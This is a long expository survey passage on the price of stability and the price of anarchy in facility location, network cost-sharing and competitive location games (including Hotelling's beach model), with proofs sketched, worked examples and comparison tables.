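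The price of stability is exactly 2. Suppose there is one facility with no opening cost, which agent 1 can join for free and agent 2 can join for 1.01. Each agent pays 1 if they are apart. Agent 2 prefers to stay out, so every equilibrium has a total cost of 2, while joining together has a total cost of 1.01. The ratio approaches 2 as agent 2's joining cost approaches 1.

The upper bound comes from a function that counts each separation cost once, whereas the social cost counts it twice, once for each agent. This function is an exact potential when there are no opening costs, but with opening costs an agent's move can raise it, so Anshelevich and Zhu also let whole groups move. If the users of a facility will not cover its opening cost, they leave together, and the function falls. The process ends at an equilibrium that costs at most twice the optimum.

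If joining is free for both agents, staying apart is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by joining alone. That equilibrium costs 2 and the optimum costs nothing, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. Payments between agents again bring the price of stability to 1. In the example, agent 1 would lose 1 if agent 2 left, and needs to pay agent 2 only 0.01 to stay. A coordinator could pay instead. Anshelevich and Zhu prove that the payments needed to stabilise the optimum are at most a fraction 1 − 0.4 · PoS of its cost, where PoS is the price of stability. This bound is 20% when the price of stability is 2 and 60% when it is 1, though in the latter case an optimal equilibrium already exists.

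### The assumptions side by side

W is again the total demand, and the smallest demand is 1. Unless the table says otherwise, each agent has one terminal, facilities have no capacity limits, and the users of each facility split its opening cost equally.

| Assumption | Does an equilibrium exist? | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents, any connection costs | always | H(n) | n |
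| Equal agents, metric | always | between 1.77 and 2.36 | n |
| Different demands, any connection costs | always for two agents; open for more as of 2019 | at least of order ln W; matching upper bound for e-approximate strong equilibria | n |
| Several terminals per agent, metric | not always; NP-hard to decide | of order n | of order n |
| Capacities, metric | always, if there is room for everyone | H(n) | unbounded |
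| Capacities, several terminals, not metric | not always | unbounded | unbounded |
| Free use of others' facilities (selfish caching) | always | unbounded; 1 if agents can pay each other | unbounded |
| Negotiated contributions | always | 1 | n |
| Negotiated contributions, several terminals, metric | not always; NP-hard to decide | at least n − 2 | n |
| Negotiated contributions, facility cost grows as g(k), several terminals | not always | of order n/g(n) | n/g(n) |
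| Designed rule, fixed opening costs | always | 1 | n |
| Designed rule, capacities allowed | always | H(n) | n |
| Internet exchange points | always | 2; 1 if agents can pay each other | unbounded |

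## Agents who share links instead of facilities: network design games

Users of a facility split its opening cost, but each pays for its own journey. In a network design game, agents also split the cost of the journey. Each agent i chooses a path through a network between two nodes, s_i and t_i. Link e costs c_e to build regardless of how many agents use it, and its x_e users split that cost equally, so agent i pays the sum of c_e/x_e over the links of its path. The social cost is the total cost of the links in use.

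In a multicast game, all agents have the same destination t, as when homes connect to one telephone exchange. Some nodes may be junctions without an agent. A broadcast game is a multicast game in which every node except t has an agent. An upper bound for multicast games therefore also applies to broadcast games, and a bad broadcast instance is also a bad multicast instance.

The price of anarchy is n in all these classes, as in facility location, because all n agents may stay on a link that costs n even when a parallel link costs 1. The price of stability depends much more on the kind of network.

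### One-way and two-way links

In directed networks, where each link works in only one direction, the price of stability is exactly H(n). The potential function gives the upper bound, and the game with successive defections gives the lower bound. That game becomes a network with a hub that every agent can reach at no cost. The shared facility becomes a link from the hub to t, and each private facility becomes a link from its owner's node to t.

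If the links work both ways, the example fails because agents can take detours, as it does in the facility version. With four agents, all of them can go through the hub to agent 4's node and share its link to t, which costs 1/4. This outcome is optimal and stable, so the price of stability is 1.

The H(n) upper bound still holds in undirected networks, whose links work both ways, because the potential function ignores direction. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues point out in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design* that the lower bound doesn't carry over. The rest of the results here concern undirected networks.

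### Two agents and three agents

Two homes can each connect to an exchange by a cable that costs 10, and a cable between the homes costs 5.1. The cheapest network uses the cable between the homes and one direct cable, for a total of 15.1. The far home would then pay 5.1 plus half of 10, or 10.1, which is more than the 10 it would pay for its own direct cable. In the only equilibrium, both homes use direct cables, which cost 20 in total, or 1.325 times as much as the cheapest network. This ratio approaches 4/3 as the cost of the cable between the homes falls towards 5.

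Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the price of stability is at most 4/3 in games with two agents and a common destination, and Christodoulou and colleagues extended this bound to two agents with any pairs of endpoints. A more general argument by Disser and colleagues gives a short proof. The agents start from the optimum and make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium. Let A be the total cost of the equilibrium's links that only one agent uses, and B the total cost of the links that both use. Let A* and B* be the same totals in the optimum.

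Suppose the two paths of the optimum share some links. Agent 1 can then travel along the optimum's other links to agent 2's endpoints and follow agent 2's path between them. The detour costs at most A*, and agent 1 would pay half of agent 2's own links. Since agent 1 does not gain by this, its own links cost at most A* plus half of agent 2's own links. The same holds for agent 2, and adding the two inequalities gives A ≤ 2A* + A/2, or

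A ≤ 4A*.

The potential has not risen, so A + 1.5B ≤ A* + 1.5B*. Adding one ninth of the first inequality to eight ninths of the second gives

A + (4/3)B ≤ (4/3)(A* + B*),

so the equilibrium costs at most 4/3 of the optimum. If the optimum's paths share no link, its potential equals its cost, and the equilibrium costs no more than that. The two homes come close to equality throughout, since A is 20, A* is about 5 and B* is 10.

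The proof relies on agent 1 being able to reach agent 2's endpoints. One-way links might prevent this, and the price of stability for two agents in a directed network is 1.5.

The exact price of stability for three agents is unknown in undirected networks. In directed networks it is H(3), or about 1.833. Christodoulou and colleagues placed the undirected value between 1.542 and 1.65. Bilò and Bove lowered the upper bound to 1.634 in 2011, and Disser and colleagues raised the lower bound to 1.571. Bilò and Bove also found that, with three agents, the value is 1.486 for broadcast games and between 1.524 and 1.532 for multicast games.

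### Broadcast games: from log log n to a constant

In a broadcast game, the social optimum is a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects all the nodes. If agents start there and make improving moves, they may build links outside the tree. By the potential argument alone, these links could raise the total cost to as much as H(n) times the optimum. The better bounds come from limiting how many of these links can remain.

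Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues took this approach in *On the Price of Stability for Designing Undirected Networks* (2006). Suppose agent p builds a new link of cost w from its own node and at first pays for it alone. A neighbour who joined p would pay at most w/2 for the link. If all agents within distance w/4 of p along the tree walk to p and follow its path, the potential falls. These neighbours also abandon any new links from their own nodes. The surviving new links with costs near w are therefore at least order w apart, so their total cost is at most a constant times that of the tree.

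But new links can have very different costs, and each cost range may add such a multiple. Fiat and colleagues still proved that the price of stability is at most of order log log n. In 2013, Lee and Ligett lowered this bound to order log log log n in *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing Games*. They let groups of neighbours move together and, at each stage, chose the outcome with the lowest potential among those that kept the required structure.

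#### How the constant bound works

Later that year, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved a bound that does not depend on n in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design*. They showed that each new link attracts agents from a much wider area than w/4.

Suppose every link of the tree costs 1, and compare two agents d links apart. Every node on the way to t has an agent, so the agent further from t uses a link with at least one user, then one with at least two, and so on. It therefore pays at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/d = H(d) more than the other, which is at most 5.19 when they are 100 links apart. If one of them builds a new link that costs 50, the other would be interested in sharing it, although that agent is far outside the radius w/4 = 12.5. The walk to the new link also costs little, because if agents join in order of distance, each newcomer shares all but the last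 link of its walk with earlier arrivals. On a straight stretch of the tree, it pays at most H(d) for the walk.

After several moves, costs may stop varying so smoothly. Bilò and colleagues therefore restore the smoothness in a step they call homogenisation. In the version with equal links, an outcome is homogeneous if the costs of any two agents d links apart differ by at most 2 · H(d)². If a pair violates this condition, some group of agents at the expensive end of the stretch of tree between them can lower the potential by walking along the tree to the next agent on the stretch and following its route from there. Some members of the group may pay more, but the change adds only links of the original tree, which cost no more in total than the optimum.

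After an agent p builds a new link, the procedure first homogenises the outcome. Let w be the cost of the link, rounded down to a power of 64. The neighbourhood of p is small enough that any two other agents in it differ by at most about w/7. There are then two cases.

If p's cost exceeds some neighbour's by more than 2w/7, p can give up the new link, walk one step along the tree towards that neighbour, and follow the path of the agent it meets. This lowers p's cost, and the new link disappears.

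Otherwise, all the neighbours join p. Each of them then pays at most half of the new link, which is at least 7w/14 less than p paid for it, and at most w/14 for the walk, so it ends up paying at least 6w/14 less than p did. Before the move it paid at most 5w/14 less than p did, because the condition above allows a difference of 4w/14 and earlier joiners may have lowered the cost of its old path by up to w/14. So joining saves every neighbour at least w/14.

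The new link survives in this case, but no other new link that starts in the neighbourhood does. The neighbourhood's size determines how much the surviving links can cost. If every link in the tree costs 1 and we ignore the proof's rounding of costs, the neighbourhood extends to the largest distance d with H(d)² ≤ w/28.

| Cost of a new link | Distance w/4 | New links' cost per unit of tree | Distance with H(d)² ≤ w/28 | New links' cost per unit of tree |
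|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 4 | about 100,000 | 0.04 |
| 262,144 | 65,536 | 4 | a 42-digit number | practically 0 |

With a radius of w/4, every size class can add the same amount, so the total grows with the number of classes. With the wider radius, expensive links must be so far apart that their contributions shrink rapidly, which keeps the sum over all classes below a constant. For trees with unequal links, the full proof charges the cost of each surviving link to nearby parts of the tree.

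The potential function has a smaller role here than in the proof of the H(n) bound. Every completed step lowers it, so the procedure must stop at an equilibrium, but the bound on cost comes from counting the surviving links. Bounding the cost of the outcome with the lowest potential could not give a constant, because Kawase and Makino found broadcast games where that outcome costs order √(log log n) times the optimum.

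The procedure constructs a low-cost equilibrium, and bounding the price of stability requires only that one exists. Agents are not expected to follow the procedure themselves, because homogenisation moves groups whose members' costs may rise, and someone must choose the order of all the steps.

The constant is very large, since one part of the accounting alone allows new links to cost 2 · 64² = 8,192 times the optimum. H(n) reaches that value only when n has more than 3,500 digits, so for any real network H(n) is the smaller upper bound. The worst known broadcast instance has a price of stability of about 1.818, and Bilò and colleagues leave the exact value open. The 2020 journal version again states the bound as a constant.

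### Multicast games: junctions without agents

For multicast games in general, the best upper bound is of order log n / log log n. Li (2018) proves this in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* by applying the two-agent comparison to many pairs of neighbours. The proof first appeared in a journal in 2009.

Again, start from the optimum and let the agents make improving moves until they reach an equilibrium. The optimum is a tree. Walk around it so as to pass each link twice, and note the order in which the agents appear. The distances between successive agents add up to at most 2 · c(s*). If two successive agents i and j are a distance d apart, neither gains by walking to the other and following its path. Adding these two conditions leaves only the links that one of them uses and the other does not. A link with x users adds c/x − c/(x+1) = c/(x(x+1)) to the sum, which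 is at most 2d. The round trip must cross every link of the equilibrium at least twice, if the destination counts as a stop, so

Σ_e c_e / (x_e(x_e + 1)) ≤ 2 · c(s*).

Links with a single user therefore cost at most 4 times the optimum in total, and links with up to three users at most 24 times. The inequality gives only a weak bound for links with many users, but these have a high potential, which cannot exceed H(n) · c(s*).

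Li combines the two estimates by choosing m so that links with m or more users make up at least half of the equilibrium's cost, and so do links with m or fewer users. The potential then limits the equilibrium's cost to 2H(n)/H(m) times the optimum, and the inequality limits it to 4m(m + 1) times the optimum. For every m, the smaller of these two bounds is at most of order log n / log log n.

As with the broadcast constant, the improvement appears only for enormous numbers of agents. Li's bound falls below H(n) only when there are more than about 4 · 10^20 agents. For a million agents, the bound is about 19 in the worst case, m = 2, while H(n) is 14.4.

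Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, explain why the broadcast proof does not extend to multicast games. A multicast equilibrium may pass through junctions that are not in the optimal tree. Tree distances from such a junction to its neighbours are undefined, so homogenisation cannot include it. If an agent's path reaches the junction by a new link, the proof has no neighbourhood that can absorb later links or cover the cost of this one.

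Freeman and colleagues prove that the price of stability is at most a constant in quasi-bipartite networks, where no link joins two junctions. A cable network has this form if every cable from a junction box leads to a home. Each junction then has only agents as neighbours, and the proof can extend the optimal tree by attaching the junction to the nearest one. It does this if the link to that agent costs at most about 1/64 as much as the link by which the junction currently connects towards t. The extended tree changes as agents move, but its total cost stays within a constant factor of the optimum. Homogenisation and absorption work as before, with distances measured in this tree instead of the optimal one. When the shortest link is too expensive to attach, the proof accounts for the junction's new link separately.

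If two junctions can be neighbours, the nearest agent may be several links away, so the extended tree may not stay cheap. Freeman and colleagues suggest that a changing tree could still be useful in a general proof.

The price of stability is known exactly for some simple networks. *Multicast Network Design Game on a Ring* (Mamageishvili and Mihalák, 2015) shows that it is exactly 4/3 for multicast games on a ring, whatever the number of agents. The optimum leaves out the ring's most expensive link. If any agent wants to switch direction, an agent next to the missing link does too, so agents can switch one after another, starting at that link and moving outwards. Fanelli and co-authors had found a value of 3/2 for rings where agents have different destinations.

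### Any pairs of endpoints

When agents have different destinations, the best upper bounds are only slightly lower than H(n). Disser and colleagues extended the two-agent argument to n agents and obtained the first bound below H(n) for every n. Their bound equals 4/3 for two agents, but its improvement over H(n) shrinks quickly as n grows. For four agents the bound is 2.069 instead of 2.083, and for 100 agents it is lower than H(n) by only about 0.0000001.

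The bound by Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, is close to H(n/2) for large n, about 0.69 below H(n). They start from the equilibrium with the lowest potential. For each agent i, they imagine an outcome in which all the others travel along the optimum to agent i's endpoints, wherever they can, and follow agent i's equilibrium path between them. Each of these n outcomes has at least as high a potential as the equilibrium. Consider a link that l agents use in the optimum. When agent i is one of the l, the other n − l agents cross the link to reach it, and when agent i is not, the l agents cross it. Averaged over all i, the link's harmonic factor is

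[l · H(n − l) + (n − l) · H(l)] / n,

which is largest when l = n/2 and then equals H(n/2). In the case where the optimum has a link that all agents use, the exact formula gives 4.91 for 100 agents and 13.77 for a million, compared with 5.19 and 14.39 for H(n).

### How bad known instances are

The highest known prices of stability for undirected networks are small constants. Fiat and colleagues gave an instance with a ratio of 12/7, about 1.714, and Christodoulou and colleagues raised the lower bound for arbitrary pairs of nodes to 42/23, about 1.826.

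Their instance is a grid with three columns and many rows. The agent at each node wants to reach the node directly above. In each row, the vertical links cost 12 on the left, 15 in the middle and 15 on the right. The horizontal links cost slightly more than 6 between the left and middle columns and slightly more than 5 between the middle and right columns. The optimum uses all the horizontal links and the left vertical links, and costs about 23 per row.

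In the middle of the grid, an agent in the right column pays only about 12 in the optimum: 2.5 and 1.5 to go left, 4 to go up, and 1.5 and 2.5 to come back. It has no reason to switch to its own vertical link, which costs 15. But in the bottom row, no agents arrive from below to share the horizontal links. The agent in the right column therefore pays 5 + 3 + 4 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 16 and switches to its own link. The agent above it then pays slightly more than 5 + 2 + 4 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 15 and switches too, and so on up the column. Once the right column has switched, the bottom agent in the middle column pays slightly more than 6 + 6 + 3 = 15, and the middle column switches in the same way. Every agent ends up on its own vertical link, at a cost of 42 per row. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium.

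*Improved Lower Bounds on the Price of Stability of Undirected Network Design Games* (Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) gives the highest lower bounds on the price of stability so far: 20/11, or about 1.818, for broadcast games, 1.862 for multicast games, and 348/155, or about 2.245, for games with arbitrary pairs. The instance for arbitrary pairs repeats a small network inside itself many times.

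Lee and Ligett give a reason why instances like those of Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues may never show unlimited growth in the price of stability of multicast games. In every cheap outcome of those instances, as in the optimum of the grid, some agent would save by leaving even if it paid the whole cost of its new path alone. But Lee and Ligett prove that every multicast game has an outcome that no agent would leave on those terms and that costs at most a constant times the optimum. Instances whose price of stability grows with n would therefore need agents who leave only because they can share links with others elsewhere. This supports the conjecture that the price of stability of multicast games is constant, but does not prove it.

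The price of stability can be higher when agents have different weights and share the cost of each link in proportion to them. Albers showed that even in undirected networks it can be of order log W / log log W, where W is the sum of the weights. Anshelevich and colleagues found that in directed networks it can be of order n when weights grow exponentially.

### Comparison with metric facility location

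Distances in an undirected network always obey the triangle inequality, because an agent can go through another node, but this does not by itself extend the constant bound for metric facility location to network design games. Both proofs compare an agent's cost with what it would pay by following another agent. In the facility game, this comparison gives a minimum length for the journeys of agents who leave early, and all these journeys count towards the cost of the optimum because each agent pays for its own.

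In a network, a hundred agents may share one long link, whose cost counts only once in the optimum. The distances of the agents who leave can therefore add up to more than the optimum's cost, and Li's inequality is effective only for links with few users. This matters less in broadcast games, because they have an agent at every node and each new link soon attracts many other agents. Multicast games may have neither distances that each agent travels alone nor an agent at every node.

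Sharing links can also lower the price of stability. In the earlier example with a hub and a village, four agents live along a road, and the price of stability is 1.55. Suppose that the agents also split the cost of the road, and that a common destination t is linked to both facilities, which makes the network a ring. The optimum sends everyone to the hub for a total of 12. The agent in the village pays 3 + 1/2 + 0.5/3 + 7.5/4, or about 5.54, far less than the 12.04 it would pay to open the village facility. The optimum is therefore stable, and the price of stability falls to 1. For any ring with a common destination, the price of stability is at most 4/3.

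No later improvement on the upper bounds for multicast games or arbitrary pairs has come to light, so whether they have a constant price of stability still appears to be open. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) cites only Anshelevich and colleagues' 2004 paper and the 2013 broadcast paper for network design, but it is a study of road traffic and mentions the topic only in passing.

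| Game | Price of stability at least | Price of stability at most |
|---|---|---|
| Directed network | H(n) | H(n) |
| Undirected, two agents | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Undirected, three agents, any pairs | 1.571 | 1.634 |
| Undirected, three agents, multicast | 1.524 | 1.532 |
| Undirected, three agents, broadcast | 1.486 | 1.486 |
| Undirected ring, multicast | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Undirected ring, any pairs | 3/2 | 3/2 |
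| Undirected, broadcast | 1.818 | a large constant |
| Undirected, multicast, quasi-bipartite | 1.818 | a large constant |
| Undirected, multicast | 1.862 | order log n / log log n |
| Undirected, any pairs | 2.245 | about H(n/2) for large n |
| Metric facility location, for comparison | 1.77 | 2.36 |

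## Facilities placed by competing firms or by clients' reports

The agents so far have used facilities and shared their costs. Competing firms instead open the facilities, and each tries to maximize its number of customers or its profit. When a game's objective is total gain instead of total cost, the ratios below are the optimal value divided by the equilibrium value.

Papers on these games measure social welfare in different ways. Some add the firms' profits to the customers' gains, others total the customers' travel, and others count the customers who get any service. Even when the price of stability is 1 for the firms, the customers may lose a lot.

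### Firms that choose a site and then set prices

Adrian Vetta introduced a game in 2002 in which each firm has a list of possible sites, and serving a customer from a site has a cost, such as delivery. Play has three steps. Each firm first opens a facility at one of its sites. It then quotes each customer a price, which may differ between customers. Finally, each customer buys at the lowest price offered, unless that is more than the service is worth to them.

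The outcome of the last two steps is easy to predict. Suppose service is worth 10 to a customer, and delivery costs firm A 2 and firm B 5. Firm B cannot charge less than 5 without a loss, so A charges 5, or slightly less, and wins the customer. A's profit is 3 and the customer gains 5, for a total of 8. Without A, firm B would serve the customer and the total would be 10 − 5 = 5. A's facility therefore adds 3 to the total, which equals its profit. The same is true of B, whose profit and contribution to the total are both 0.

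The same holds for every customer, so each firm's profit equals what its facility adds to total welfare, the sum of all profits and all customers' gains. When a firm moves, the welfare that the others would produce without it stays the same. Total welfare therefore changes by exactly the mover's gain or loss, which makes it a potential function. The outcome with the highest welfare is then an equilibrium, because no move can raise welfare, and the price of stability is 1. When agents share opening costs, the price of stability can exceed 1 because the potential differs from the social cost.

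Bad equilibria can still exist. Suppose one customer lives in the east and one in the west, and each values service at 10. A facility can serve the customer on its own side for free but cannot serve the other. Firm 1 can open on either side, while firm 2 can open only in the west or stay out. In the optimum, firm 1 opens in the east and firm 2 in the west, for a welfare of 20. But if firm 1 opens in the west and firm 2 stays out, welfare is 10 and neither firm gains by changing its choice. Firm 1 would earn 10 on either side, and firm 2 would earn nothing in the west because competition would push the price down to zero.

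A two-player example in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) has the same structure. The paper also proves that the worst-case ratio stays at 2 when players care partly about total welfare.

Every equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare. Suppose we add the optimum's facilities to those of an equilibrium, one at a time. A facility adds less welfare when more facilities are already open, so each addition raises welfare by at most what its owner could earn by moving there from its equilibrium location. In an equilibrium, this is no more than the owner's present profit. Together, the additions therefore raise welfare by at most the sum of the firms' profits, which cannot exceed the equilibrium's welfare. The enlarged set contains every facility of the optimum, so the optimal welfare is at most twice the equilibrium's.

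The argument assumes that adding a facility never lowers welfare, which is true if sites are free. The price of anarchy is then at most 2 for any number of competing firms, whereas in the cost-sharing game with n players it can be as high as n.

### Two vendors on a beach

Firms behave differently if they cannot adjust their prices. In an example that goes back to Harold Hotelling's 1929 article, two vendors sell the same ice cream at the same price on a beach 1 km long. Sunbathers are spread evenly along it and walk to the nearest vendor. If the vendors stand at 1/4 km and 3/4 km, the average walk is 1/8 km, the shortest possible, and each vendor serves half of the sunbathers.

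That arrangement is unstable because the left vendor can move to just short of 3/4 and win almost three quarters of the sunbathers. As Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2017) recall in *Shapley Facility Location Games*, the only equilibrium has both vendors at the centre. If the vendors stand apart, either gains by moving towards the other. If they share a spot away from the centre, either can step towards the centre and win more than half of the sunbathers. At the centre, a vendor who moves away loses customers. The average walk at this equilibrium is 1/4 km, twice the optimum. Because the equilibrium is unique, the price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 2.

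Vetta's pricing would keep the vendors apart, because a vendor can charge each customer no more than its rival's delivery cost. Suppose there are 160 sunbathers who value ice cream highly, and delivery costs 1 per kilometre. With its rival at 3/4, the vendor at 1/4 serves 80 sunbathers and earns 30. At 0.74 it would serve 119 but earn only about 1.20, because its delivery costs would be almost the same as its rival's. Under fixed prices it would gain from this move, since a vendor needs to be only slightly nearer than its rival to win a customer, whereas under Vetta's pricing its profit on each customer depends on how much nearer it is.

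Hotelling's own model also let the vendors choose prices, and he concluded that they would still meet in the middle. D'Aspremont and co-authors found a flaw in this argument in 1979, as Fournier and Scarsini (2018) recount in *Location Games on Networks*. If travel costs grow with the square of the distance, two vendors who set prices want to be as far apart as possible. Many later papers therefore fix the price, an assumption that suits newsstands or pharmacies.

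With fixed prices and customers who always buy, the firms' total revenue is the same wherever they locate. If revenue were the measure, the price of anarchy and the price of stability would both be 1, even with the two vendors at the centre. Fournier and Scarsini therefore have the firms compete for customers but measure the outcome by the customers' total travel.

### More firms, longer roads

With more than two firms on the line, the outermost firm at each end of an equilibrium always shares its location with another firm, because a firm alone there could move inwards and gain customers without losing any. Three firms have no equilibrium, because they could meet this condition at both ends only by all standing at one spot, and one of them could then step aside and take nearly half of the line or more.

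With four or more firms, one firm in each of the two pairs is redundant, so the best equilibrium of n firms serves customers only as well as n − 2 firms could, and the price of stability is n/(n − 2). In the worst equilibrium with an even number of firms, all of them stand in pairs.

| Firms on a line of length 1 | Optimal average distance | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
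|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | none | none | – | – |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 1/24 | 1/16 | 1/12 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/40 | 1/32 | 1/20 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 100 | 1/400 | 1/392 | 1/200 | 1.02 | 2 |

A circle has no ends, so evenly spaced firms are stable there and the price of stability is 1. With n firms, the price of anarchy is 2 if n is even and 2n/(n + 1) if n is odd.

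Fournier and Scarsini prove that on any road network, as the number of firms n grows, the price of stability tends to 1 and their upper bound on the price of anarchy tends to 2. Each firm's customers form stretches of road leading away from it, and the customers on a stretch of length z travel z²/2 in total. If the network has length Λ, some firm has at most Λ/n customers. No stretch in an equilibrium can be longer than Λ/n, because this firm would move there and take it over. Total travel is therefore highest when n stretches have length Λ/n and the rest have length zero, which gives Λ²/(2n). The optimum divides the network into about 2n stretches of length Λ/(2n), which gives Λ²/(4n). This is half as much, hence the bound of 2.

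Road junctions add a correction that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of firms, so the price of anarchy can be slightly above 2 when n is finite. On three equal roads that meet at a point, it is 1.89 for 25 firms and between 2.03 and 2.11 for 27. With four to seven firms, there is no equilibrium on these roads.

Fournier and Scarsini's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when there are enough firms, but that number can be large. It is three firms per road, plus five times the ratio of the network's total length to the length of its shortest road. The ring road with ten hubs, where poor coordination made customers travel six times as far, has 1,000 short side roads. Its threshold is 9,030 firms, so the theorem does not guarantee an equilibrium with ten firms.

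### Customers who do not simply go to the nearest firm

Hotelling's result also depends on customers always walking to the nearest vendor, however small the difference in distance. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz instead assume that each customer draws a random standard and picks at random among the firms that meet it. Closer firms are more likely to meet the standard, and a customer buys nothing if no firm does. In their version of the beach, a vendor at distance x satisfies a sunbather with probability 1 − x, and the vendors settle at 3/8 and 5/8 instead of at the centre.

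The inefficiency of the equilibrium depends on the measure here too. The average distance to the nearest vendor is 5/32 in this equilibrium and 4/32 in the optimum, a ratio of 1.25. The share of sunbathers who buy is 27/32 in the equilibrium and 28/32 in the optimum, a ratio of 1.04. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that an equilibrium exists for any number n of firms and any distribution of customers, and that the price of anarchy is at most (2n − 1)/n, a bound that some instances reach.

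Customers may also want to avoid queues, as in *Two-Stage Facility Location Games with Strategic Clients and Facilities* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021). Firms first choose sites, and each customer then divides their spending among the firms within reach to minimize their longest wait. A firm's waiting time equals the total spending it attracts, and each of the k firms tries to maximize that total. An equilibrium always exists. Welfare is the total spending of all customers who have at least one firm within reach.

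The price of anarchy is at most 2. Suppose an equilibrium serves customers who spend W in total, while the optimal placement serves customers who spend more than 2W. The customers served only by the optimal placement then spend more than W, so at least one of its k sites would attract more than W/k from them. Some firm earns at most W/k in the equilibrium and would gain by moving to that site, which contradicts the equilibrium.

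The best equilibrium can be nearly as bad as the worst. Suppose three firms can each open in a town with 31 customers or in either of two villages with ten customers each. If all three open in the town, they attract 31/3 ≈ 10.33 customers each, more than a village has. All three therefore open there, and this is the only equilibrium. It serves 31 customers, while one firm in each place would serve all 51, so the price of stability is 51/31, or about 1.65. In similar examples with k firms, the ratio approaches 2 − 1/k as the populations grow.

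A firm in the town earns 10.33 although the other two firms could serve all the same customers without it. In Vetta's pricing game, such a firm would earn nothing. Krogmann and colleagues show that their game still belongs to the wider class for which Vetta proved the bound of 2. In that class, each firm must earn at least what it adds to welfare, and the firms together must not earn more than the total welfare. But the proof that the price of stability is 1 requires each firm to earn exactly what it adds.

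The measure does not include waiting time, and queues are shorter in the equilibrium. The town's customers face a load of 10.33 in the equilibrium, compared with 31 in the optimum. If the measure gave enough weight to shorter waits, the planner might also put more than one firm in the town.

#### Customers who cannot divide their spending

Few people split one restaurant visit between two restaurants, so in *Equilibria in Two-Stage Facility Location with Atomic Clients*, Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues (2024) assume that each customer spends everything at one firm, possibly chosen at random. With k ≥ 2 firms, the price of anarchy is then exactly 2, and the price of stability is still at least 2 − 1/k.

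Equilibria always exist if all customers spend the same amount, but they may not if the amounts differ. In one example with no equilibrium, two firms compete for three customers who spend 3, 2 and 1. The customer who spends 3 can reach all three sites, the customer who spends 2 can reach only site 2, and the customer who spends 1 can reach only site 3. The customer who spends 3 joins the firm where the others spend least.

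| Sites of the two firms | Their takings | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | from site 2 to site 1, to take 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | from site 3 to site 2, to take 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 2 | from site 1 to site 3, to take 4 |

The last move brings the firms back to sites 2 and 3. If both firms share a site, one of them takes at most half of what the site attracts and can take more by moving to another site. Krogmann and colleagues also construct games in which some firm can always raise its takings by a factor of almost 1.618. When customers spend different amounts, deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

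### Bakers and millers

Buyers and sellers may also choose their locations at the same time. In *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik, 2025), millers can set up anywhere, but each baker can choose only from certain locations. Each agent maximises the number of agents of the other kind at its location, divided by the number of its own kind there. An equilibrium always exists, and welfare is the number of bakers who have a miller at their location.

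With L locations and M millers, the price of stability is exactly

1 + (min(L, M) − 1)/M.

If there are at least as many locations as millers, this equals 2 − 1/M, the same as the lower bound for firms competing for customers who avoid queues. The worst case works in the same way. If 31 bakers are tied to a town and ten to each of two villages, three millers all settle in the town, because each gets 10.33 bakers there and would get only ten in a village.

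The price of anarchy, however, equals the number of bakers. Suppose there are ten bakers, who can each work either at a shared market or in their own village, and one miller. If every baker stays in its village and the miller joins one of them, nine bakers have no miller. This outcome is stable because the miller would find nobody at the market, and a baker who went there alone would find no miller. If they all met at the market, every baker would have a miller. In the two-stage games, customers respond after the firms have moved, so a firm that opens at a good site can rely on customers to come, whereas the miller cannot rely on the bakers to follow it to the market.

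The loss looks slightly larger when only bakers are counted than when all agents are. Krogmann and colleagues show that the sum of all agents' payoffs in an equilibrium is the number of millers plus the number of bakers served. In the town example, the ratio is 51/31 ≈ 1.65 for bakers alone and 54/34 ≈ 1.59 for all agents.

### The mall effect

Shoppers often prefer a place with many shops to a single shop nearby. *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy*, published in June 2026, models this by dividing the distance a customer travels by the number of shops at the destination. Travelling 2 km to a pair of shops is then as good as travelling 1 km to a single shop.

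On Hotelling's line, this makes it optimal to put all the shops at the centre. Two shops there give an average distance of 1/4 and an average cost of 1/8, which is also the average cost with shops at 1/4 and 3/4. No arrangement of k shops has an average cost below 1/(4k), the average cost when all k are at the centre.

Placing all three shops at the centre is also an equilibrium, with each serving a third of the customers. If one moved to 1/4, it would attract the customers between 0 and 1/3, which is still a third, and no other spot would be better. The price of stability is therefore 1, and an equilibrium exists for every number of shops, including three.

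Ten shops at the centre make customers travel ten times as far on average as ten evenly spaced shops would. The equilibrium is optimal, with a ratio of 1, only if customers value having ten shops in one place enough to make the longer journey worthwhile, as the cost formula assumes.

Bad equilibria can be worse than on the classic line, where the price of anarchy is at most 2. The bound here is 225/64, or about 3.52. The proof is harder because a shop's customers can live in separate stretches of the line. Suppose a road ends at kilometre 17, with ten shops at kilometre 6 and two at kilometre 14. A customer at kilometre 16.5 has a cost of 2.5/2 = 1.25 at the pair and 10.5/10 = 1.05 at the ten, so they choose the ten even though the pair is nearer. The proof has to limit how many such customers an equilibrium can have.

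### Clients who misreport where they live

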